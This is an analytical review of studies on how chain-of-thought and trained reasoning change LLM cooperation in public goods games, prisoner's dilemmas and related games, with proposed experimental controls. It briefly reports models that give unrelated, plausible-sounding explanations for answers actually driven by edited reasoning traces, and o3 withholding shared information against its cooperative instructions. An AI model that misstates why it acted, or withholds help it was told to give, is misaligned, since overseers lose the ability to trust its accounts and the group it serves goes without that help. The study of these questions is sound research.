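Truncating a reasoning trace would still give a different result from setting an effort label. A model at low effort can plan a short argument and finish it, while a truncated trace may stop halfway through a payoff calculation. Truncation measures which action the model is more likely to choose at a given point in a longer train of thought.

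*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* comes closest to varying how much a model reasons in a social dilemma. The researchers ran 250 games, 50 against each opponent. After every sentence of a trace, they asked the model which action it would choose and read the probability of defection. In one round they examine closely, the opponent had always cooperated. The model initially leaned towards cooperation and spent ten sentences repeating the prompt. Around the middle of the trace, it became confident that the opponent would always cooperate, and within about five more sentences it switched to defection.

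Across the whole experiment, the model settled on its choice a median of 98% of the way through the trace. A budget that removed the last tenth could therefore have changed many decisions, or at least left them open. The direction of the change depended on the opponent. The model learned to exploit players who always cooperate, and when it recognised tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate in return. It often mistook tit-for-tat for a player who always defects, and then it defected too. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace.

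These late decisions affect how to read an average dose-response curve. If each trace switches abruptly but after a different number of tokens, the average will slope gently, as though every token had a small effect. Plotting individual traces alongside the average would show whether they also change gradually. The experiment covered a single distilled model, so other models may settle on a choice much earlier.

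## Prompted chain of thought compared with trained reasoning

Thinking toggles and reasoning budgets exist only in models that developers have trained to reason. Researchers can test how reasoning affects a model without that training by instructing it to write out its reasoning before it chooses.

### GPT-4o with reasoning steps and with reflection

Li and Shirado tested prompted chain of thought in GPT-4o before they compared separate models. GPT-4o played their four-player public goods game 100 times in each condition. In the chain-of-thought conditions, it had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a list of reasoning steps followed by a conclusion that named the chosen option. The researchers set the number of steps.

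GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without the extra reasoning steps, a condition Li and Shirado count as one step. The rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps, to roughly 36% if they mean percentage points or 38% if they mean a share of the baseline. With 15 steps it was 33%. That is 63 points below the one-step rate, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance cannot explain the drop.

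In a separate condition, Li and Shirado let GPT-4o answer and then sent it another message, quoted in their preprint: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered cooperation by 57.7%. With 100 trials, a percentage-point difference would be a whole number, so the figure must be relative to the starting rate. A fall from 97 contributions to 41 would match it.

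Li and Shirado summarise one five-step trace from GPT-4o. The model clarified its objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and finally took account of uncertainty and maximised its self-interest. The game's instructions had not told it to maximise its own points and described the preferable strategy as uncertain, so GPT-4o supplied that goal itself while reasoning. Given that goal, it should keep the points, because doing so earns 50 more whatever the others do. One trace can't show how often this happened, but Li and Shirado have published their data, so someone could count the traces in which GPT-4o adopts this goal and check what it chose after the other traces.

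### Format, length and content change together

Asking for reasoning steps changed the length and content of the text before the choice, as well as the format of the reply. According to the preprint, only the chain-of-thought conditions used JSON. The 96% baseline appears to come from plain-text replies, since it equals GPT-4o's result in the main comparison of models. The format therefore changed when steps were first added, but not as their number grew. Similarly, cooperation fell by about 60 points with the first five or six steps and then barely changed, as the further drop of about 4 points is well within its margin of 13.

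This result would appear if the effect came entirely from the format, or if the model needed only a few steps to work out that keeping the points earns more. Having GPT-4o reply in JSON with a conclusion but no list of steps would distinguish these explanations.

The reflection result counts against a pure format effect, because those replies were in plain text and cooperation fell almost as far. But asking for a second answer can suggest that the first was wrong. GPT-4o's first answer was nearly always to contribute, so a tendency to switch when challenged would look like a drop in cooperation. An experimenter could test this by putting a first answer of "Option B" (not contributing) into the conversation and then sending the same message. If GPT-4o switched to contributing, the message would be causing it to change its answer regardless of what it answered first.

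Written reasoning does not always lower GPT-4o's contributions this far. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, GPT-4o filled in a reasoning field before every choice and still contributed an average of 13.71 of its 20 tokens. The two results are compatible because that game allowed punishment and had no condition without reasoning.

*The Memory Curse* also compares replies with and without step-by-step reasoning from the same model weights. When players could see the last 80 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of decisions without reasoning and in 6.9% with it. This example was chosen by finding the game that strained each model most. For Llama, that was a trust game, where a player can hand over points in the hope that some come back. In the other three games, Llama cooperated in 100% of decisions while reasoning with the same length of history, so the instruction to reason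 cannot have lowered its cooperation there. The study reports that removing the reasoning generally slowed the decline in cooperation as histories grew longer, but the 93-percentage-point drop is an extreme case.

### Runs repeated until the model complied

When GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps, Li and Shirado prompted it again until the number was right, so their results include only runs that complied. This could bias the results if compliance is related to the choice. For example, if GPT-4o can justify contributing in a few sentences but takes longer to argue for keeping the points, runs that end in a contribution would miss the 15-step requirement more often, and discarding them would lower the measured cooperation rate.

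Let c be the cooperation rate across all first attempts, and let k₁ and k₀ be the shares of cooperating and defecting attempts that have the right number of steps. Then

measured rate = c·k₁ / (c·k₁ + (1 − c)·k₀).

In an invented case with c = 50%, k₁ = 30% and k₀ = 60%, the measured rate is 33%.

For this selection to produce the whole drop, GPT-4o's true cooperation rate at 15 steps would still have to be 96%. Defecting runs would then have to produce the requested number of steps about 49 times as often as cooperating runs, and at least 94% of all attempts would have to fail. But Li and Shirado say that the wrong number of steps occurred only occasionally. Even if a fifth of first attempts had failed and all of those had ended in a contribution, the true rate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.33, or 46%. Selection may therefore have exaggerated the drop, but it can't account for most of it. Reporting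 the choice in every first attempt, whatever its length, would remove the doubt.

#### The same problem in a human experiment

Li and Shirado took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), which reported that people in a four-person public goods game contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Li and Shirado describe their models as showing the same pattern. Excluding people who did not comply with the timing instructions made a large difference to the human result.

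*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered replications of one of the original experiments. In the time-pressure condition, 65.9% of participants failed to answer within the limit, while only 7.5% in the delay condition failed to wait as instructed. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay, in percentage points.

| Participants included | Original study | Replications |
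|---|---|---|
| All eligible participants, whether or not they kept to the time limits | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The replications show an effect only when the analysis leaves out people who broke the time limits. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but removing the slow two-thirds of one group leaves people who would decide quickly under any instructions. If generous people tend to decide faster, those who remain will contribute more even when the deadline has no effect.

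If excluding a few people from the delay group hardly changed its average, the figures imply that people who met the deadline gave about 10 points more than the delay group and people who missed it gave about 6 points less. *Registered Replication Report* concludes that the results are consistent with selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

GPT-4o may cooperate less after reasoning whether or not people do. The parallel with human behaviour adds little support to Li and Shirado's result, and they acknowledge that human experiments on the question have had mixed findings.

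### Controls that separate content from length

An experimenter can find out which feature of the reasoning matters by writing the reasoning and letting the model add only its choice. If every piece of reasoning has the same length and format, differences in cooperation must come from the content.

| Text before the choice | What a fall below the no-text baseline would point to |
|---|---|
| Filler, such as a passage on an unrelated subject | The format or the length of the text |
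| Neutral analysis that restates the rules and payoffs without judging them | Attention to the payoffs |
| Analysis of the player's own payoff | Reasoning from self-interest, if the filler and neutral texts cause no fall |
| Analysis of the group's total payoff | Something about analysis in general, even when it favours contributing |
| A trace from another run or another model | The content of that trace, if filler of equal length causes no fall |

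The most useful comparison is between the text about the player's own payoff and the text about the group's payoff, because they use the same numbers to support opposite conclusions. In Li and Shirado's game, contributing lowers the player's own payoff by 50 points and raises the group's total by 100. If cooperation fell after the first calculation but not after the second, the effect would depend on whose payoff the reasoning was about, and it would be misleading to say that reasoning in general makes GPT-4o less cooperative.

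*The Memory Curse* used a similar control for the record of past rounds. In the trust game, it kept 80 rounds visible but replaced up to 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the low rates had come from the history's content, not its length. Researchers could apply the same control to reasoning traces.

A reasoning step can also introduce content that the prompt does not contain. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4o play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then flipped the payoffs. GPT-4o's defection rate rose from 0 to 0.70 without a reasoning step, but only to 0.35 with one. In its reasoning, GPT-4o identified the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the prompt had not named, and the study suggests that this made it rely more on presumptions about the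 familiar game. Flipping the payoffs can change which action is selfish, so the result is weak evidence about generosity, but it does show that reasoning can make a model less responsive to the payoffs it is given.

#### Swapping traces between models

Swapping traces separates the text from the weights that respond to it. Let Y(m, t) be the cooperation rate when model m chooses after reading traces written by model t. For an old and a new model,

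Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] + [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)].

Changing the traces while keeping the new model fixed gives the effect of the text. Changing the model while keeping the old traces shows how differently the two sets of weights respond to the same text. An experimenter could run all the combinations with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, since both models' weights are public. They would first have to remove any sentence that announces the final choice from each trace, or the model might just copy it.

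### Editing traces and testing whether they matter

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that inserting text into a model's reasoning trace can change its answer to questions unrelated to social dilemmas. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared almost every time. They then began the trace with a reason for leaving him out and let the model continue. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

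However, the inserted text contained a reason and also a decision, for example that the model must avoid Einstein. The experiment shows that models often follow a decision inserted into their trace, but not that an argument without a decision would have the same effect. In a public goods game, inserting "I must choose Option B" would test something different from inserting a calculation of what each option earns.

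Among studies of social dilemmas, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, comes closest to this kind of experiment. It studies a distilled model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and also compares the model's choice before the first sentence of its trace with its choice after the last. The paper reports the probability of the best action, which we can convert into a probability of cooperating for the four opponents against whom the best action stays the same throughout.

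| Opponent | Best action | Cooperation before the trace | Cooperation after the trace | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 72.9% | 16.7% | −56.2 |
| Always defects | Defect | 65.8% | 6.4% | −59.4 |
| Chooses at random | Defect | 68.0% | 13.2% | −54.8 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 71.3% | 35.2% | −36.1 |

After writing its trace, the model was less likely to cooperate with each of the four opponents, including tit-for-tat, against which cooperating gives a higher long-run payoff. The weights, game history and final question were the same before and after the trace, so this is good evidence that the trace lowers cooperation in this model. The result may not hold for other prompts, because the question here was which action best served the player's long-run interest. The "before" measurement also forces the model to choose with an empty trace, which may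 be unlike anything in its training.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested how sentences depend on one another by removing them one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. They treated two sentences as causally linked if removing the earlier one had at least eight times the usual effect at that distance. The method measures a sentence's influence on the rest of the reasoning, not on the final choice. It can also miss reasons that the model states more than once. In one round, the model worked out its opponent's strategy from several parts of the history, each sufficient on its own, so removing one sentence left the others in place. Replacing whole traces would avoid this problem, but no published study of a social dilemma seems to have done so.

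#### Trace faithfulness

A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, which reading the trace cannot establish. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting and attributed some models' lack of cooperation to deliberate choices. The study acknowledges that the thoughts may justify choices instead of determining them. Replacing the trace with different reasoning is a more direct test, because the choice should not change if it was fixed before the model wrote the trace.

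When editing a trace changes the model's choice, it shows that such text can influence the model, but the model's own trace may still have had little influence in an ordinary run. Some influences on a choice may also never appear in the text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues decoded likely words from a model's internal activations. In 70.6% of rounds they found words about punishment that never appeared in the trace, and in 73.9% they found unwritten words about exploitation. Deleting every written mention of exploitation might therefore leave its influence in place.

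Asking the model to explain itself is an unreliable substitute. Hao and colleagues asked models why the expected item was missing. When the inserted reason was blatantly hostile, the models mentioned it in fewer than 10% of cases. They usually gave an unrelated explanation that sounded acceptable.

### Why trained reasoning is a different treatment

GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials with 15 reasoning steps, and o1 contributed in 20%. It is tempting to use the prompted result to split the gap between the two models:

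20 − 96 = (33 − 96) + (20 − 33) = −63 − 13.

On this reading, reasoning accounts for 63 of the 76 points, and all other differences between the models account for 13, with a margin of about 12. But the 63 points are an effect on GPT-4o, and o1's own trace could affect o1 differently.

Reinforcement learning changes how a model reasons as well as its weights. A trained model may check its work more, consider other options and rely more on the trace when it answers. Asking GPT-4o for a list of steps in JSON does not train it to do any of this, so the two treatments could lower cooperation to similar levels for different reasons.

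Training a model on reasoning can also raise cooperation. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on public goods traces that considered the long-term consequences of a choice. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. The paper selected traces for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore simply have learned to copy that choice. Training a second copy on the same choices with the reasoning removed would test this.

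Post-training that does not aim to produce long reasoning can also have large effects on cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models after pretraining, fine-tuning on example responses, and further training on preferences or rewards. All the models wrote a rationale before choosing. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with 40 past rounds visible, average cooperation was 53–54% after pretraining, 13–16% after fine-tuning and 9–12% after the last stage, depending on the payoffs.

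The pretrained models cooperated about half the time however large the benefit of cooperating was, so they may have been choosing almost at random. If so, the fine-tuning may have taught them to understand the game instead of making them less generous. Either way, comparing checkpoints can isolate the effect of reasoning training only if their training was otherwise the same.

### The two-by-two design

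A two-by-two design measures the effects of the training and the trace together by testing a model before and after reasoning training, each time with the trace off and on. The cooperation rates in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Trace off | Trace on | Effect of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 90% | 60% | −30 |
| After reasoning training | 70% | 20% | −50 |
| Effect of the training | −20 | −40 | |

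The main effect of the trace is its average effect across the two checkpoints, (−30 − 50) / 2 = −40 points. The main effect of the training is its average effect across the two trace settings, (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30 points. The interaction is the difference between the trace's effects after and before training, −50 − (−30) = −20 points. In this example, the training lowers cooperation even without a trace, and it makes the trace lower cooperation further.

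A paired comparison includes only the 90% and the 20%. The 70-point drop between them is the sum of the trace's effect before training (−30), the training's effect without a trace (−20) and the interaction (−20).

The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects. With 100 independent trials in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 8 points for each main effect and 16 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 8 points would take 400 trials per cell.

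A floor effect can also create an interaction. Suppose the trained model cooperated 20% of the time with the trace off. Its trace could then lower cooperation by at most 20 points, so the interaction would be at least +10 even if the trace had become more persuasive.

The "on" condition is also hard to match across the two models, because the untrained model needs an instruction to reason and the trained one does not. Giving both models the same instruction keeps the prompt constant, but they will still write different traces. Adding a condition in which both models read the same prepared traces would show whether the interaction comes from what the trained model writes or from how it responds to a trace.

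### Open checkpoints that could fill the table

Several open models would allow at least an approximate version of this experiment. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family that includes a reasoning version, Think. Its developers fine-tuned Think on reasoning examples, trained it on preferences between answers, and then applied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Liu and colleagues tested the Instruct version of Olmo 3 in their cooperation games, but not Think.

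Comparing Instruct with Think would still not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of other differences in post-training. An experimenter would also have to check whether Instruct had learned from long reasoning traces, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Comparing Think checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning would isolate the effect of that stage, but the earlier checkpoint would already have been fine-tuned on reasoning examples.

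*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning checkpoints on tests of whether models understand that someone holds a false belief. Both the instruction-tuned and reasoning checkpoints were more accurate overall than the base models. But when the cue to the person's belief was implicit, reasoning training worsened performance, while instruction tuning improved it. The study measures each checkpoint against the base model, so its figures for reasoning checkpoints include the effects of all training after the base model.

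R1-Zero offers a cleaner test of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek applied that training directly to V3-Base. But a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so its choices in the "before" cells may reflect a poor grasp of the task.

A distilled model and its original are easier to run, but comparing them would measure the effect of distillation, not reinforcement learning. Van Erven and colleagues, using GovSim, and Hakimov and colleagues, using negotiation games, both compare distilled models with their counterparts, but neither group separately tests each model with the reasoning trace on and off.

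No published cooperation experiment appears to fill all four cells with any of these models, though searches have been limited. The results of Tirapongprasert and colleagues already provide the "after" row for a distilled model. Researchers could complete the table by running the Qwen model that the distilled model came from on the same game histories, with and without reasoning.

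## How the game and the prompt change the measured effect

Even a completed two-by-two table would describe only one game and one prompt. Changing either one often shifts the same model's cooperation rate by more than many reported effects of reasoning.

### Different baselines for the same model

The three models in this table are all non-reasoning models.

| Model | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
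| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% across Affonso's cooperation games | 96% of prisoner's dilemmas and 100% of public goods games in Li and Shirado's experiment |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas | 14.34 of 20 tokens, or 72%, in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with punishments |
| GPT-4o | About 20% of public goods games in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment | 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods games |

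By comparison, turning thinking on changed the cooperation rate by six points or less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A different baseline makes it harder to predict what reasoning would do in a game or prompt that the study did not use. It does not bias a comparison within one study, because both conditions use the same game and prompt.

GPT-4o's two results are the most surprising, because the incentives were so similar. In both games, players made a single decision and got back half of each contributed point (2/4 in Li and Shirado's game, 1.5/3 in Tewolde and colleagues'). Yet the two rates are about as far apart as those of GPT-4o and o1. Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximise its own points and to reason step by step, while Li and Shirado's baseline prompt did neither. When Li and Shirado asked for 15 reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of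 trials. The instruction to reason may therefore explain most of the gap, with the stated goal, the group size and the wording explaining the rest.

The prompts also differ in what they state about the future.

| Study | Rounds | What the prompt states about the future | Goal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | 1 | Future interaction is uncertain | None |
| Affonso | Mostly 10 | The number of rounds | None in the example he prints |
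| Tewolde and colleagues, basic games | 1 | No further rounds | Maximise own points |
| *The Memory Curse* | Up to 500 | A 99% chance of another round | Maximise own total payoff in the long run |

Telling a model how many rounds it will play can greatly change its choices. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% to 56.9% in the tenth. The measured difference between the two models was therefore much larger in the last round than in the first.

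Option order can also matter. A preference for the first option may have raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's cooperation rate in Li and Shirado's games. That preference cannot by itself explain the model's 8.3% cooperation rate in Affonso's games, because Affonso randomised the order, so a model that always picked the first option would cooperate about half the time.

### Floor and ceiling effects

The baseline also limits how large an effect can be. Suppose reasoning always divides the odds of cooperation by seven. The table shows the result for three invented baselines, with the approximate number of trials per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level.

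| Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning | Change in points | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | −37.5 | 20 |
| 98% | 87.5% | −10.5 | 90 |
| 2% | 0.3% | −1.7 | 600 |

A change in odds that is obvious from a baseline of 50% is almost undetectable from one of 2%. For the last row, an experiment with 100 trials per condition would probably produce two cooperative choices without reasoning and none with it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

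A floor effect hides decreases in cooperation but not increases. If reasoning made a model more cooperative, its rate could still rise from 2%. The reverse is true of a ceiling effect.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-4o and o1-preview in a stag hunt, where players earn the most if they all hunt the stag, but a player who expects the others not to join in does better with a safer choice. The comparison hit both limits, since both models cooperated 0% of the time without communication and 100% of the time when players could first send a one-word message. The equal rates of 0% cannot show whether o1-preview was less inclined to cooperate than GPT-4o. The equal rates of 100% are evidence against a large drop, but even a selfish player has no reason to defect once it expects the others to hunt the stag.

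### CoopEval's one-shot games

*CoopEval* (ICML 2026) shows the clearest floor effect in this literature. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with none, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507.

The models played four dilemmas, which differ in how many steps of reasoning lead to defection:

- In the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, defection is the dominant strategy. The prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator.
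- In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second whether to share the returns. Not investing is the best choice only once the first player has worked out that the second does better by keeping everything.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, with $2 added for the player who named it and $2 taken from the other. Naming $5 is never better than naming $4 and sometimes worse. With $5 ruled out, the same holds for $4 against $3, and then for $3 against $2.

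If a model defects because it has worked out the game's logic, reasoning should make the most difference in the traveler's dilemma, which takes the most steps to solve. But the recent models defected consistently in all four games, usually in every trial, whether they reasoned or not. Only GPT-4o cooperated, about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

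Of these models, only Gemini 3 Flash in its non-reasoning condition had to decide without explaining itself. Tewolde and colleagues count Qwen3-30B as a non-reasoning model, but they prompted it to reason step by step, as they did GPT-4o. The Gemini results show that a recent model can defect without writing any reasoning, at least under this prompt. They do not show that reasoning has no effect, because the cooperation rate had almost no room to fall. They are better evidence that reasoning does not increase cooperation, since an increase would have been visible.

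#### Whether the stated goal produces the floor

All the models were told to maximise their own points, as in Kundu and colleagues' similarity experiment, so their defection may partly reflect how well they follow instructions.

Some evidence suggests that the instruction contributes to the floor. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's games, where the printed example gives no goal. But those games had ten rounds, and Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 models defect in the last one, when their choice can no longer affect later rounds. A single-round game may therefore lead to defection even without any instruction about points.

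The instruction does not reduce cooperation to a floor in every model, since GPT-4o also received it and still cooperated. But GPT-4o may not have been cooperating out of generosity. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognised the dominant action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". In those cases, its cooperation rate reflects a mistake about the game.

Varying the goal and the thinking toggle independently would separate their effects. Gemini 3 Flash could play each dilemma with no stated goal, with its own points as the goal, and with the group's points as the goal, each with thinking on and off. If its baseline rose above the floor without the instruction, the effect of reasoning would become measurable.

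### Changing the game so that cooperation pays

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. These rules remove the floor, so they give another way to look for an effect of reasoning.

With repetition, the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Consider a player who cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. Against this player in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the chance of another round. Defecting at once is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

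2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5.

An 80% chance is therefore more than enough to sustain cooperation.

With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a partner's past actions. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone, so that delegating is never worse than choosing for oneself.

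Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay the cooperator 1.5 points, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, because it earns 2 points instead of 1.5 when the partner cooperates and 1.5 instead of 1 when the partner defects.

The table gives average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

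| Mechanism | All models | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.133 ± 0.038 | 0.085 ± 0.037 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.650 ± 0.119 | 0.627 ± 0.138 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | 0.200 ± 0.158 | 0.284 ± 0.147 |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.227 | 0.089 ± 0.061 | 0.146 ± 0.115 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.853 ± 0.075 | 0.868 ± 0.071 |
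| Contracts | 0.801 | 1.138 ± 0.059 | 1.055 ± 0.061 |

Changing the rules had a large effect, and turning reasoning on had little or none. If the margins are standard errors, none of the six differences between the Gemini conditions exceeds its standard error. Payoffs can exceed 1 under contracts because one player can pay another.

But these figures are payoffs, which also depend on what the other players do. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o was the most cooperative model and had the lowest payoff, −0.132, because the others exploited it. Even a whole group can cooperate more and earn less. In a public goods game with punishment, Madmoun and Lahlou found that communication raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens.

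The Gemini comparison has another weakness under mediation and contracts. Every player proposes a mediator or a contract, and the group votes on which to use. Gemini without reasoning could therefore benefit from a contract that a reasoning model designed. Testing groups in which every player has reasoning off would show whether Gemini could do as well without that help.

Most of the written justifications for cooperating under these mechanisms cited the player's own payoff or equilibrium play. This fits the idea that the models were following their instructions in both settings, defecting or cooperating depending on which gave them the higher payoff.

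### History length and written reasoning

*The Memory Curse* varies the game and the reasoning together over a much wider range. Seven open models played four dilemmas, similar to CoopEval's, against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The number of past rounds the players could see varied from 0 to 80. In one setting the players reasoned briefly in writing before each choice, and in the other they gave only the choice.

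The table shows the percentage-point change in the cooperation rate with written reasoning, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the seven models.

| Game | No visible history | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −54.1 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Public goods game | −35.5 | +3.0 | −5.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | −26.5 | +10.3 | −17.3 |
| Trust game | +1.6 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
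| Average | −28.6 | +1.9 | −10.4 |

Reasoning sharply lowered cooperation when players could not see any past rounds, the condition closest to a one-shot game. In these prisoner's dilemmas, the seven models cooperated 97% of the time on average without reasoning and 43% with it, and every model cooperated less when it reasoned. When players could see one past round, every model cooperated at least 99% of the time with or without reasoning. Two experimenters using the same models and payoffs could therefore report a very large effect of reasoning or little to none, depending on whether they showed players the previous round.

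The effect in the first column is small for the trust game because cooperation had little room to fall. Without history or reasoning, no model cooperated more than 9.8% of the time.

Longer histories lowered cooperation in both settings, but more so with reasoning. Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, average cooperation fell from 77.2% to 50.0% with reasoning and from 75.3% to 60.4% without it. The interaction is the difference between these two falls:

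(50.0 − 77.2) − (60.4 − 75.3) = −12.3 points.

Averaged over the games, the estimate is negative for each of the seven models. Treating the models as the sample gives a 95% interval from about −20 to −4. These results support the study's conclusion that written reasoning makes long histories more damaging. The study suggests that the models use their reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

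Reasoning had large effects in both directions that the averages don't show. With 80 rounds visible, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, raised it in four and made no difference in seven.

| Model and game, 80 rounds visible | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 85.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, traveler's dilemma | 100.0% | 35.3% |
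| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 0.0% | 53.0% |

Reasoning raises Gemma's cooperation in one game and lowers it in another with the same history length, so even for one model, reasoning has no single effect on cooperation.

Some of the largest differences depend on how the study defines cooperation. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of $5 counts as cooperation. With two rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 0.7% of the time without reasoning and 99.2% with it. But its average payoff without reasoning was 4.00, so both players were almost always claiming $4. The 98.5-point increase in the cooperation rate therefore reflects a rise of about one dollar in their claims.

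The published data also contain some inconsistencies. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 0.0% of the time in the public goods game with two or five rounds visible, but 79.2% with three. Several other three-round results differ from the rest in a similar way, so that column may come from a different setup. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs also don't match the stated rules. With reasoning and no history, Mistral-7B cooperated 81.7% of the time, which should give an average payoff of 181.7, but it earned 166.8. That matches a game in which the two players receive 200 points between them, instead of 300, when one defects and the other cooperates. If the cooperator still got nothing, the defector got 200, no more than for mutual cooperation, and the game was less of a dilemma than the rules imply.

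Finally, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B normally write a trace before answering, so they may have reasoned in both settings.

### Low cooperation when helping is free

In a social dilemma, a selfish player and one who misunderstands the game can make the same choice. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* distinguishes unwillingness to cooperate from inability in a setting where a player loses nothing by helping.

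Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for 20 rounds on tasks that need pieces of information held by other agents. An agent can look up who holds a piece, request it and submit the task once it has everything. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps a copy. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Agents hold two tasks at a time and need two rounds to complete them, so perfect play yields about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed the best policy completed 204.

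The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score should indicate that they are unwilling to share. When software fulfils all the requests, a low score suggests that the agents failed to ask for the right pieces or submit finished tasks. The table shows results for five of the eight models as a share of perfect play.

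| Model | Ordinary play | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did poorly in ordinary play, for apparently opposite reasons. o3 completed nearly all the possible tasks once it no longer depended on others to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily when asked but was bad at requesting and submitting. A study that recorded only the number of completed tasks would have classed both as uncooperative.

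The automatic requests do not isolate willingness perfectly. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests. The software asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, so it may have produced more messages than o3-mini could handle. If so, o3-mini's score of 17.2% partly measures competence.

Two results beyond that condition strengthen the evidence that o3 was unwilling. Explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39.3% of its private thoughts, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A small bonus for each piece shared raised its output by 190.7%, from about 34 tasks to 100. But clearer instructions also raised its output, by 82.6%, so unwillingness was probably not o3's only problem.

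Even genuine unwillingness to share in this game is not the same as selfishness, because withholding a piece earns the sender nothing and a purely selfish agent would have no reason to prefer it. o3 described information as a "bargaining chip" although the game has no trading. It seems to have treated the task as a negotiation, and a model with that habit might also defect in a prisoner's dilemma without caring only about its own points.

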